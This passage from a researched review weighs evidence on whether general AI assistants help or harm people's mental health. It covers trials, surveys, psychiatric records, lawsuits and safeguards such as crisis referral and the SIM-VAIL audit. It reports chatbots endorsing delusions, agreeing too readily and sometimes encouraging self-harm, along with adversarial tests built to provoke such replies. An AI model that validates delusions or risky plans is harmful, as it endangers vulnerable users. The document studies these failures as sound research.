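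The large trials in the general population are also consistent with the prediction, but they test it only weakly. Sohn and colleagues found an effect of 0.07 for therapy chatbots in people without a significant health problem, so a month of conversation would probably do little for a typical adult. The large trials also compared one conversation with another, so the expected difference between groups is even smaller.

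ChatGPT's effect on anxiety is harder to judge. Neither trial with an untreated control group found a clear benefit, whereas phone apps had an effect of 0.26 on generalised anxiety. Therapy chatbots may also do little for anxiety, since *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* found an effect of 0.40 on depression but only 0.03 on anxiety.

The trials were too short to show whether the benefit lasts. In RESiLIENT, the benefit of the skills taught lasted, while that of the encouraging emails and weekly questionnaires faded.

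Commercial interests don't clearly bias these results towards general assistants. Four of the 11 authors on Fang and colleagues' paper worked at OpenAI, but the paper reports several findings unfavourable to ChatGPT. Some authors on Luettgau and colleagues' paper were affiliated with Limbic, which makes AI tools for mental health care, so any commercial bias there might run against general assistants.

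The models that researchers named in these trials all date from 2024 or earlier. Newer assistants may do better. They are less likely to turn a distressed person away in two sentences, as GPT-4 did in the Afghan trial. The psychiatrist John Torous expects general models to become more capable and safer quickly, according to JMIR.

But newer models may improve in ways that matter little for depression. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they had become steadily more inclined to act like a friend. In their trial, this tendency made no difference to emotional health. Nancy's advantage over an equally empathetic ChatGPT suggests that newer assistants would help more if they guided people through useful exercises, provided people were willing to try them.

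## Surveys, conversation records and case reports

About a third of people in the UK have used AI for emotional support or social interaction in a single year, and roughly one in ten do so every week. OpenAI's figures imply that more than a million ChatGPT users a week show signs of planning suicide. These figures don't measure whether the conversations make people better or worse. Case reports of delusions and suicides show how a conversation can go badly wrong, but not how often that happens.

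### How many people use assistants for support

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a census-representative survey of 2,028 people in the UK. In the previous year, 33% had used AI for emotional purposes, including support, companionship and social interaction. Of the respondents, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Among the UK's about 55 million adults, these shares correspond to roughly 18 million people over the year, 4.4 million weekly users and 2.2 million daily users.

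The true numbers may be somewhat lower, because the survey may have questioned the same people as Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial. Both were AISI projects with 2,028 participants. People willing to talk to a chatbot every weekday for a month probably like chatbots more than the average adult does.

Other estimates range from about 25% to 50%, according to *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (2026). Some of those surveys covered the general population and others only people who already used chatbots, so the percentages don't describe the same group. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* reports a July 2026 UK survey in which 31% of people who used a language model at least weekly used it for personal and emotional support. In the same survey, 67% of respondents trusted such models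 for health information.

*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) cites a nationwide survey of almost 11,000 people aged 13 to 17, in which 25% had used chatbots for mental health support.

Regular use is less common than these figures suggest. For *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) screened 4,387 adults in April 2024 through a website that recruits people for online studies. Only 10% named emotional support or mental health among their reasons for using AI. The researchers then removed people who had used ChatGPT for this only once or twice, and those who had misunderstood the question or dropped out. That left 270 people, or 6% of those screened.

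About three-quarters of these regular users turned to ChatGPT for support a couple of times a month or less, and only 6% did so almost every day or more. Most therefore used it for support far less often than Kuta asked participants to.

Most participants (73%) found ChatGPT "helpful" or "very helpful", and only one found it not helpful at all. But the researchers had excluded people who tried it once or twice and gave up, who were the most likely to be disappointed.

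*Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2026) surveyed psychology students and a more general group of users and found that negative experiences were uncommon. But it cautions that feeling helped doesn't show that chatbots improve mental health. Although the students had a positive attitude toward chatbots, most wouldn't recommend them for that purpose.

### What other help users have

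Most of the regular users in Luo and colleagues' study had no current therapist for ChatGPT to replace, though some might have looked for one if they hadn't had ChatGPT. Of the participants, 13% were seeing a therapist, 46% had seen one in the past and 38% never had. About 27% had a diagnosed mental health condition, and 17% took psychiatric medication.

Interviews suggest why people turn to general assistants for emotional support. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied 18 US adults who did so at least weekly, and followed some of them for up to six months. Several had given up therapy because of the cost, and others faced long waiting lists or had lost their insurance. Some had friends to talk to but didn't want to be the one who always complains.

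Most of these people had started using an assistant for work, study or planning and gradually began to discuss personal matters with it. Most used it to fill gaps in their support, such as the hours when a therapist wasn't available. They valued its patience and low cost, but some also became dependent on it or said it confirmed only their side of a conflict. The sample is too small, and includes too many frequent users, to show how common either experience is.

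People with experience of treatment may be more cautious. For *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in the UK with mental health conditions who had used language models for support. Participants found the models useful for everyday worries, intrusive thoughts and loneliness, but inadequate for trauma or suicidal thoughts. That boundary seems sensible, but people may find it hard to keep to in a crisis, and OpenAI's records show that many users raise suicidal thoughts.

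### What conversation records show

In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published an automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions (OpenAI, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT*, 2025). The software found no signs of empathy, affection or support in the vast majority of conversations, though the announcement gives no percentage. Even among the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice feature, only a small group had emotional conversations much of the time.

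This is consistent with the surveys. If someone has 300 conversations with ChatGPT in a year and three are about a break-up, they count in a survey as using it for emotional support, even though 99% of their conversations are about something else. The software could also have missed people who asked about a serious problem in a matter-of-fact way.

OpenAI later estimated how many users show signs of serious distress in a given week, in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts two of the shares into numbers of people, using ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time. The same conversion works for the third, emotional attachment:

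| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap, because one person can show more than one sign, so adding them up would count some people twice.

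The numbers are also uncertain because the signs are so rare. OpenAI acknowledges that catching enough real cases means tolerating some false alarms. Suppose that 1,000 users in a million are planning suicide, and that the software catches 800 of them but wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else. It would flag about 1,500 people, or 0.15%, and nearly half would be false alarms. The count could also be too low, since the software can't detect people who never mention their plans.

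A weekly figure doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly total could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, to 62 million, if they were different people each week. OpenAI would need to follow individual users over time to find the true number.

These figures are best read as a measure of need, because they show how many vulnerable people could benefit from a good reply or suffer from a bad one. They do not measure harm. Any group of 800 million people includes many who are suicidal or psychotic, and some of them will tell an assistant. The 0.15% would be the same whether ChatGPT had calmed those people, made them worse or had no effect. It could even rise if ChatGPT improved and people in distress came to trust it more.

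### Links with depression and loneliness

Studies of individual users address harm more directly, but most can't separate cause from effect. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) covered 119 articles on possible harms. The 36 that dealt with emotional dependence or similar problems generally found that people who depended more on chatbots were also more depressed, anxious or lonely.

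Such a link could arise even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 adults are depressed, and that half of the depressed adults and a quarter of the others use an assistant for support. Of the 275 users, 50 (18%) would be depressed, compared with 50 of the 725 non-users (7%). Users would be more than twice as likely to be depressed, only because depressed people were more likely to turn to an assistant for support.

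Surveying the same people more than once helps to show whether anxiety and depression come before dependence on chatbots or after it. Diel and colleagues describe a study by Huang and colleagues that surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice. Those with more anxiety and depression in the first survey tended to be more dependent on chatbots by the second, but early dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. A wish to escape from problems partly explained the link between earlier symptoms and later dependence.

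That is the best evidence in the review that distress leads to heavy use more than heavy use leads to distress. But it comes from one study, which measured dependence rather than the amount of use.

The term "dependence" also needs careful interpretation. Diel and colleagues cite a survey in which 76% of 1,000 chatbot users showed light to moderate dependence. Many of the questionnaires used to measure dependence come from research on smartphone or internet addiction, and nobody has checked them against a clinical assessment. A questionnaire that classes three-quarters of users as dependent is probably measuring ordinary habits as well as serious problems.

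The review can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good, because Diel and colleagues excluded articles about benefits. They also found very little research on what happens to people after a bad reply. Of the 29 studies on mental health support, 18 tested chatbots' replies to simulated users, so they couldn't observe harm to real people.

### Psychiatric records

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions or hallucinations. "AI psychosis" is an informal name for psychotic symptoms that appear or get worse as someone uses a chatbot. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) looked for AI psychosis in the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They searched the notes for AI-related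 words, kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, and read the remaining notes.

Researchers found 28 patients whose chatbot use had made their psychosis worse, which is 0.013% of everyone who received mental health care, or one in 7,700. The risk among chatbot users is unknown because the researchers don't know how many of the other patients used chatbots. If a third of all the patients had used AI for emotional purposes, as in AISI's survey, the 28 would be 0.04% of those users. Among patients with psychotic disorders whose notes described chatbot use, the share was 28 out of 45, or 62%. That is far too high as an estimate of the risk, since clinicians have little reason to record ordinary chatbot use.

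Even the count of 28 is uncertain, because it leaves out patients whose clinicians never asked about chatbots and could include some who would have become just as ill without using one.

For 17 of the 28 patients, this was their first psychotic episode, but 16 of the 28 had previously stayed in a psychiatric hospital and 25 had taken psychiatric medication. The researchers judged that chatbot use had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases and had amplified existing symptoms in 18.

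Of the 28 cases, 24 came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, although that period makes up only a little over half of the study. GPT-4o was known to agree with users too readily, which could have reinforced delusions. But by then more people were also using chatbots, and more clinicians knew to ask about AI psychosis.

The convergence that Bergson and colleagues report between their 0.013% and OpenAI's estimates for psychosis and mania means little. OpenAI counted users who showed possible symptoms in one week, whatever the cause, while Bergson and colleagues counted, over more than three years, patients whose symptoms had worsened with chatbot use.

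Psychiatrists at Aarhus University in Denmark searched the records of roughly 54,000 patients with mental illness and found 181 notes that mentioned chatbots, according to Futurism. DistilINFO reports 38 harmful cases, or about one patient in 1,400. That is five times the American share, but the Danish team looked for any harmful consequence, not just worse psychosis.

Aarhus University's *New research* reports that records of possible harm became more common over time, which again could reflect wider use or greater awareness. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, argues that chatbots are risky for people with severe mental illness such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. Caution is reasonable because most trials exclude such people, so there is little evidence that chatbots are safe for them, and the records contain some evidence that they aren't.

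### Reports of delusions and suicides

The most serious harms have come to light mainly through the press. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, found 71 news articles about 36 cases, published between September 2025 and January 2026. Of the 61 articles with a clear outcome, 35 reported a suicide and 12 a stay in a psychiatric hospital. These numbers count articles, so a death that ten newspapers covered would count ten times, and we can't tell from them what share of the 36 people died by suicide.

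The articles rarely contain enough information to judge what caused the outcome. Chat logs or screenshots were the main evidence in 34 of them, and a police or medical report in only one. More than half did not make clear whether the person had a history of mental illness, and only four mentioned any other explanation for the outcome.

Doctors' case reports give more medical detail, but that often makes the cause look less certain. Aquilina describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at hospital with delusions of grandeur and hallucinations. Over three months she had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot, which suggested she had supernatural powers. But she also had a fever and cold symptoms and hadn't been sleeping at all, and illness and lack of sleep can both contribute to confusion and delusions.

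In another report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (2026), the doctors considered the chatbot one of several factors that affected the patient's behaviour, willingness to accept treatment and worsening mental state, but not the primary cause. Chatbots may often play this role, making an existing illness worse or harder to treat.

A good case report can establish that a pathway to harm exists. The chat log can show that an assistant endorsed a delusion, and the patient's later actions can show that they believed it. Showing that the patient would have stayed well without the chatbot is much harder. Recovery after giving it up would suggest that it contributed, but patients usually start treatment at about the same time. *Characterizing the spiral* (2026), a review of delusions associated with AI, concludes that no reported case has established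 that a chatbot caused them. In many cases it is unclear whether the person had a new illness, a worsening of an old one, or unusual beliefs that fell short of psychosis.

Case reports can't show how often harm occurs, because nobody knows how many similar cases went unreported or how many people had similar conversations without coming to harm. Some cases would also be coincidences. Roughly one person in 10,000 worldwide dies by suicide each year. At that rate, about 80,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would die by suicide in a year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. If it raised or lowered the risk by 1%, the difference would be 800 deaths a year, which would be impossible to detect by counting news stories.

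The reported cases still matter. If an assistant encourages someone to harm themselves, its developer has good reason to fix the fault before learning how common it is. Because trials with a few hundred participants can easily miss such rare events, case reports may be the first sign of a danger.

### Lawsuits

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that users would trust it and spend more time with it (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). They also allege that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourage users to harm themselves or others. The states are seeking court-ordered changes to ChatGPT,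 penalties and damages.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would keep adding safeguards, though no system can be perfect. It also said it wanted to work with states on industry-wide rules. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), which quotes the reply, also reports dozens of private lawsuits against OpenAI and earlier suits by Florida and British Columbia.

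All the incidents in the allegations could date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a teen version of ChatGPT with stronger protections, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states doubt that the current version is any safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of the new protections didn't work as intended.

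The courts are unlikely to settle how often ChatGPT causes harm. The states are suing under consumer protection laws, so much will depend on whether OpenAI misled people about its product's safety. A state might be able to prove that without showing how many users were harmed. Private suits may examine more closely whether ChatGPT contributed to a death, but each would cover only one person. The cases could still help researchers if they make internal safety records or complete chat logs public.

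To find out how much assistants add to the risk of psychosis, researchers could compare how much people used chatbots in the months before a first episode with how much similar people without psychosis used them over the same period. They would need dated chat logs as well as patients' memories. Someone in the early stages of mania may sleep very little and send thousands of messages, so researchers would need to determine whether the heavy use began before the illness or resulted from it.

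## Safeguards: which ones trials tested and which they only used

Randomised trials have tested few safeguards. The best evidence is for regular symptom checks that prompt a therapist to step in, though it comes from a trial that studied insomnia and measured improvement rather than harm. Trials of messages that encourage people to contact a helpline had mixed results. Most other safeguards, such as entry screening and staff who read conversations, were in place while researchers tested something else. If everyone in a trial has the same safeguard, the trial can't show what would have happened without it.

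### The Koko trial of crisis referral

Many websites and apps automatically show a helpline number when someone mentions suicide. Little research has examined whether young people then use it, according to Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources*.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) tested a way to make people more likely to use crisis services. The trial took place on Koko, an anonymous app where people describe stressful situations and help one another see them differently. The app randomly assigned 39,450 people to one of two versions as they joined in August and September 2017.

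Software checked every post for signs that someone might be at risk of serious, imminent physical harm. If it was more than 95% confident that a post signalled a crisis, it acted without human review. Otherwise, three trained moderators reviewed the post, which took them 77 seconds on average. This process flagged 1,580 people, or 5.4% of those who posted.

Everyone flagged saw a list of crisis services that suited their country and problem. In the control version, they then carried on using the app. The other version first asked how likely they were to use the services, and only 21.8% said "very likely". The app showed the rest a menu of possible reasons for not doing so:

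| Reason for not using a crisis service | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| "I just want to chat" | 53% |
| Don't want police called | 43% |
| Thoughts too intense | 31% |
| Don't trust professionals | 20% |
| Don't have a phone | 14% |

Each reason led to a short message. For example, people who feared a visit from the police read that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases.

About 11 hours later, 48.9% of people given this version said they had used a crisis service, compared with 39.8% of controls. That is one extra person for every 11 given it. The relative increase was 23%, with an interval from 3% to 46%.

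Only 41% of the flagged people answered the follow-up questions. If none of the others used a service, the rates would be 20.5% and 16.1%, or one extra person for every 23. People at high risk seemed slightly less likely to answer, so the result is least certain for them. The app had also just encouraged one group to use the services, and some of them may have reported doing so to please the researchers. Morris co-founded the company that runs Koko.

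The trial measured whether people contacted a service but didn't measure whether the service helped them. *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* (Gould, 2025) describes interviews with 155 users of a US crisis line for veterans. Nearly 83% of the suicidal callers said the contact had helped stop them from killing themselves. But the line had referred all 155 to a suicide prevention team, so the interviews left out callers who had only the first conversation.

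In a Dutch trial based on Koko's, messages addressing people's reasons for not contacting a helpline did not increase immediate contact. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, recruited visitors to the national helpline's website who had severe suicidal thoughts but were reluctant to get in touch. Everyone chose their main reason for being reluctant from a list. Half then read a message that addressed that reason, with quotes from counsellors and someone who had sought help, while the others read general advice.

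Of the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of those shown the tailored message clicked through to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of the others. The margin of error for the difference is about seven percentage points, so an increase as large as Koko's nine points is unlikely. In their protocol, van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2023) had based the trial's size on Koko's result, so it was large enough to be a fair test. People who read the tailored message did say they were slightly more likely to contact the helpline later. The helpline is anonymous, so the researchers couldn't check whether they did.

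About a third of people in both Dutch groups clicked through to the page about contacting the helpline, while usually fewer than 10% of people who take the website's self-test do. Both groups answered a question about why they hadn't called, which may have made some of them reconsider, and the trial ended with just two buttons, "exit" and "helpline". A prominent link may therefore matter more than the message beside it, though neither trial tested this.

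The reasons people gave also differed. In the Dutch trial, the most common was that their problems weren't serious enough. Jaroszewski and colleagues had left a similar reason off Koko's menu because they couldn't tell through the app whether the person was wrong, and a reply that disagreed might seem dismissive.

### Symptom checks that lead to action

Repeated questionnaires can show that someone isn't improving, but they help only if something then changes. Forsell, Jernelöv and colleagues tested both steps together in 251 Swedish patients taking a nine-week guided internet course for insomnia (*Proof of Concept for an Adaptive Treatment Strategy to Prevent Failures*, 2019). In week four, an algorithm used the patients' questionnaires and progress to predict that 102 of them were unlikely to benefit.

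The researchers randomly assigned half of the 102 patients to continue as before. A therapist phoned each of the others for about 30 minutes to find out what was going wrong, then adjusted their support. These patients might get phone calls, printed lessons or more reminders, but the treatment itself stayed the same.

Symptoms fell by more than half in 47% of the patients who received adjusted support and 25% of the others, or one extra person for about every five who received it. The odds of treatment failure were 0.33 times as high with adjusted support. The adjustments took therapists about 14 extra minutes per patient per week for the remaining five weeks.

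This is good evidence that checking progress and acting on it can increase the benefit of a guided course. It is weak evidence about safety because the trial excluded people with severe depression or suicidal thoughts that needed immediate attention, and too few people deteriorated to compare the groups. A Swedish feasibility study, *Personalized Transdiagnostic Cognitive Behavior Therapy With Midtreatment Stepped Care*, later applied a similar approach to students with depression or anxiety.

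Studies of ordinary psychotherapy support the same conclusion. *Implementation of a routine outcome monitoring and feedback system for psychotherapy* cites a meta-analysis in which giving therapists regular feedback on their patients' symptoms improved those symptoms slightly and reduced dropout by 20%. Some of the studies in the meta-analysis had no control group.

Giving the feedback only to the person with symptoms seems to help much less. In the German DISCOVER trial, adults who scored at least 10 on the PHQ-9 but had no recent diagnosis received no feedback, a standard message that they had significant symptoms of depression, or a version tailored to their answers. Both messages recommended seeing a professional and linked to services. *Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening* (Sikorski, Löwe and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither DISCOVER nor an earlier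 trial found that such feedback reduced depression or led more people to get treatment.

In their own analysis, Sikorski and colleagues looked for harm among 948 participants. After one month, suicidal thoughts had become more frequent in 12.3% of people who got the standard message, 8.1% of those who got the tailored one and 6.4% of those who got none. The difference between the standard message and none had a p-value of 0.01. But they made 16 comparisons, which gives about a 15% chance that at least one would look this strong by luck. By six months there was no clear difference.

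When an assistant tells someone they seem depressed and should see a doctor, this is closer to what happened in DISCOVER than in the insomnia trial. The assistant can at least answer questions afterwards, unlike the German messages in DISCOVER, but nobody phones the person to find out what went wrong.

### Risk monitoring at an online clinic

MindSpot is a free Australian clinic that offers therapist-guided internet CBT. Most people sign up without a doctor's referral, and the clinic accepts people with symptoms of any severity, so it sees many people whom trials would exclude.

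*Procedures for risk management and a review of crisis referrals* (Nielssen, Dear and colleagues, 2015) describes how the clinic checks for suicide risk. Everyone who joins answers questions about suicidal thoughts and plans. Anyone who answers yes immediately sees contact details for crisis services, and a therapist phones as soon as possible to ask about past attempts, access to lethal means and how soon the person might act. The person then makes a safety plan that names at least three people or services to contact if they get worse. If they can't guarantee their safety for 24 hours, the therapist refers them to a local crisis team or the emergency services.

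The checks continue during treatment. Patients fill in the PHQ-9 every week, and staff receive an alert if someone reports a suicidal plan, if their score rises by more than five points, or if it passes 20. These are the results for the year to June 2014:

| Result of monitoring | People |
|---|---|
| Completed an assessment | 9,061 |
| Reported suicidal thoughts | 2,366 (26.1%) |
| Reported a suicidal plan or intent | 213 (2.4%) |
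| Needed an urgent referral | 51 (0.6%) |

Staff notified the police in three cases, and an ambulance attended in another. Nearly all the other patients accepted a referral to local services. Each urgent referral took about three hours of therapist time, including calls to the patient and to services near them. Although 2,599 people had enrolled in a course, only three of the 51 referrals came during treatment, so most of the emergencies were found at the first assessment.

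A later study, *Circumstances of suicide after registration with a national digital mental health service* (Nielssen, Staples and colleagues, 2023), shows how far such checks can predict deaths. The researchers linked the records of 59,033 people who had registered with MindSpot to Australia's death records and found that 64 had died by suicide within two years of their last contact.

The clinic had urgently referred 285 of the 59,033 people, and four of them (1.4%) died by suicide, compared with about 0.1% of everyone else. The checks therefore identified people at much higher risk, but 60 of the 64 deaths were among people who hadn't seemed to need an urgent referral. Some of them may have become suicidal long after they last used the service.

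The study had no control group, so it can't show whether the checks saved lives. Even a good system would miss many deaths, because suicide is rare and its warning signs are common. Over the full follow-up, most of those who died were also getting face-to-face care, and about half of those with adequate records had been in hospital in the previous six months. An assistant's users may have no such care, so a missed warning could matter more for them.

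### Safeguards that were only in place

Entry screening uses questionnaires or interviews to exclude people who need more help than a programme can give. For example, the protocol in *Effectiveness and mediators of change of an online CBT intervention for students* excludes anyone with suicidal thoughts and refers them to other services. Screening makes a trial safer without making the programme safer for the people it excludes. MindSpot phones such people instead of turning them away, which costs more.

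A course also has a fixed end, which limits how long someone can rely on it but ends support for people who still need it. The course trials didn't compare a fixed end with open-ended access. The closest evidence is Kraut and Yang's finding that people who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely, but most of them had used it for productivity.

Staff review can catch both a suicidal message from a user and a bad reply from the software, as it did in the Therabot trial. But reading every conversation takes a lot of staff time and leaves users with little privacy.

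Some studies have a plan for each level of risk. In *Development, feasibility, and acceptability of a smartphone-based ecological momentary assessment*, young people rated their urge to kill themselves from 0 to 10. Those who scored 6 to 8 received a message about seeking help. Staff also phoned anyone who scored 9 or 10, and notified that person's emergency contact if they couldn't reach the person within two hours. The plan is sensible, but the study had no comparison group without it, so it couldn't show whether the plan helped.

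| Safeguard | Best evidence | Result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular human guidance | Randomised trials | Small short-term benefit, larger in severe depression | Often up to ten minutes per user a week |
| Symptom checks followed by a therapist's help | One randomised trial, in insomnia | Fewer treatment failures; effect on harm unknown | 14 extra minutes a week per at-risk patient |
| Answering reasons for not using a crisis service | Two randomised trials | Reported use rose in one; clicks did not rise in the other | Very little per user |
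| Automated feedback on depression | Two randomised trials | No benefit; possible short-term rise in suicidal thoughts | Very little per user |
| Phone checks and urgent referral | Records of an online clinic | Identifies people at high risk; effect on deaths unknown | Three hours per urgent referral |
| Staff review of conversations | In place during trials | Staff found some dangerous messages; effect on harm unknown | Staff time and loss of privacy |
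| Entry screening | In place during trials | Unknown | Excluded people need help elsewhere |
| Fixed end | In place during trials | Unknown | Support stops for people who still need it |

We can't assume that the human guidance in the first row also prevents serious harm. In Simon and colleagues' trial of online skills training, a coach supported the participants, but more of them harmed themselves than in the comparison group.

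### What general assistants have in late 2026

General assistants have versions of some of these safeguards. ChatGPT is the most useful example, because OpenAI has described its features in some detail:

| Feature | How it works | Closest safeguard in the trials |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis messages | ChatGPT suggests a helpline to users who mention suicide | The list of services that both Koko groups saw |
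| Distress detection | Software looks for signs of suicidal planning, psychosis or mania | Koko's software |
| Routing | A model that reasons for longer answers sensitive messages | None |
| Break reminders | ChatGPT suggests a pause during a long session | A fixed end, but users can ignore the reminder |
| Parental controls | Parents can set quiet hours and may get an alert if a teenager seems to be in acute distress | Emergency contacts |
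| Trusted contact | A person the user has chosen gets an alert after human review | Emergency contacts |

None of these features regularly measures symptoms, so ChatGPT has no equivalent of the safeguard with the best trial evidence. It could offer a short questionnaire every few weeks to people who often discuss their mood. But in the insomnia trial, the benefit came from what a therapist did with the answers, and DISCOVER suggests showing people their score is not enough.

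Developers mostly evaluate their safeguards by grading replies in test conversations. In its October 2025 report on sensitive conversations, OpenAI said that an updated GPT-5 met the company's standards in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose conversations in which models were likely to fail, so the remaining 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. Clinicians who graded replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so some of the failures may be matters of opinion.

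These results suggest that the model improved, but OpenAI wrote the standards as well as running the test.

A model's safety can also depend on the instructions it receives. Lalwani and Salam (2026), in *The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents*, gave six models 80 messages in which an invented user wanted support for something unhealthy. Each model answered under three conditions: no special instructions, instructions to be supportive, and instructions to validate the user's feelings strongly.

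Ordinary supportiveness did not clearly reduce safety, but with strong validation the average score for suggesting outside help fell from 1.26 to 0.75 out of 2. When one user asked for encouragement to keep up a streak of not speaking to anyone, several replies praised their independence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and MiniMax-M2 stayed safe under all three sets of instructions, so the trade-off between warmth and safety isn't inevitable. Still, a developer who makes an assistant warmer should test its safety again.

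### The SIM-VAIL audit

The most detailed outside test is SIM-VAIL, from *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). One language model plays a vulnerable user, a second is the chatbot under test, and a third grades the replies.

The researchers wrote 30 user profiles by combining five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six aims, which included getting a belief confirmed, getting help with something risky and relying on the chatbot emotionally. A model played each user in three conversations with each of nine chatbot models, which made 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. The researchers also instructed the model playing the user to steer the chatbot towards a failure.

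On a scale from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful), Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score, at 1.02. GPT-5 came next at 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Simulated users with psychosis or mania drew the most concerning replies, and healthy ones drew far fewer.

Claude models also played the user and graded the replies, which might have favoured Claude. The researchers therefore tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 again with GPT-5 in both roles, and its score rose to 1.9, which is still low. They didn't retest the other models this way, so the exact ranking remains uncertain.

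Replies became more concerning as conversations went on. The study's design may explain part of this rise, because a conversation stopped once the simulated user judged that the chatbot had failed, so many ended on a bad reply. A further experiment gives stronger evidence that one bad reply leads to others. The researchers replaced the first reply that scored at least 7 with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Over the next five exchanges, the chatbot's scores were about 0.4 points lower than without the change. Catching a bad reply early may therefore make later replies slightly less concerning.

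The software's grades are about as reliable as one clinician's opinion. Across 488 ratings by 27 clinicians, the software's scores correlated with a clinician's at 0.49, while two clinicians' scores correlated at 0.41. This supports using the software to compare models, but it also shows that experts often disagree about whether a reply is concerning.

The audit is independent of the companies whose models it tested, but it has ties to Microsoft, which makes a rival assistant, Copilot, that the audit didn't include. Microsoft employs one of the two lead researchers, pays the other as a consultant, and funded the clinicians' ratings.

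The simulated users were trying to make chatbots fail, so the results don't show how often concerning conversations happen in ordinary use, as the University of Oxford notes in its announcement. The researchers also tested the models directly rather than through the companies' apps, so the audit left out trusted contacts, parental alerts and some filters, which might make the apps safer. It also left out memory of past conversations, which might make the apps more or less safe. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier.

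A larger gap is that no test of replies can show what happens to a person afterwards. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a 2026 article in *JMIR Mental Health*, argues that someone can deteriorate even if no single reply looks unsafe, for example by losing sleep, using the chatbot compulsively or withdrawing from other people. It recommends asking users after a conversation how certain they are of their beliefs and how they slept. It also proposes that patients donate their chat logs, with consent, so that researchers can link them to health records. The linked data would help show whether a model with a better SIM-VAIL score harms fewer people.

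### What the law requires

US state laws mostly regulate who may offer therapy and how chatbots respond to suicidal users. They don't require evidence that a safeguard works.

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act (2025) forbids offering therapy in the state, including through AI, unless a licensed professional provides it. Therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but may not let it conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. The law exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy. A general assistant that doesn't claim to offer therapy may therefore be exempt, even if people use it as a therapist.

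California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, covers "companion chatbots", which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Operators must have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users at risk to crisis services. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. From July 2027, they must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. The reports will show how often users saw a referral, but the Koko and Dutch trials suggest that many of those users won't follow it.

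New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. It exempts products designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help, so companies could argue that it doesn't cover a general assistant.

Medical device rules depend largely on what a company intends its product to do. The US Food and Drug Administration regulates software as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency considers a mental health product's intended purpose and how much its software does. A company that sells a chatbot as a treatment for depression may therefore need to show that it is safe and effective, while a company whose general assistant does much the same thing may not. This gives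 companies a reason to avoid medical claims, but it doesn't necessarily give them a reason to stop people from using their products for medical purposes.

### Privacy, false alarms and loss of support

A safeguard that looks for distress has to analyse private messages, and some people will say less if they know this. In the Koko trial, 43% of the reluctant users who gave a reason didn't want anyone to call the police. Someone with that fear might hide suicidal thoughts from an assistant that could alert others.

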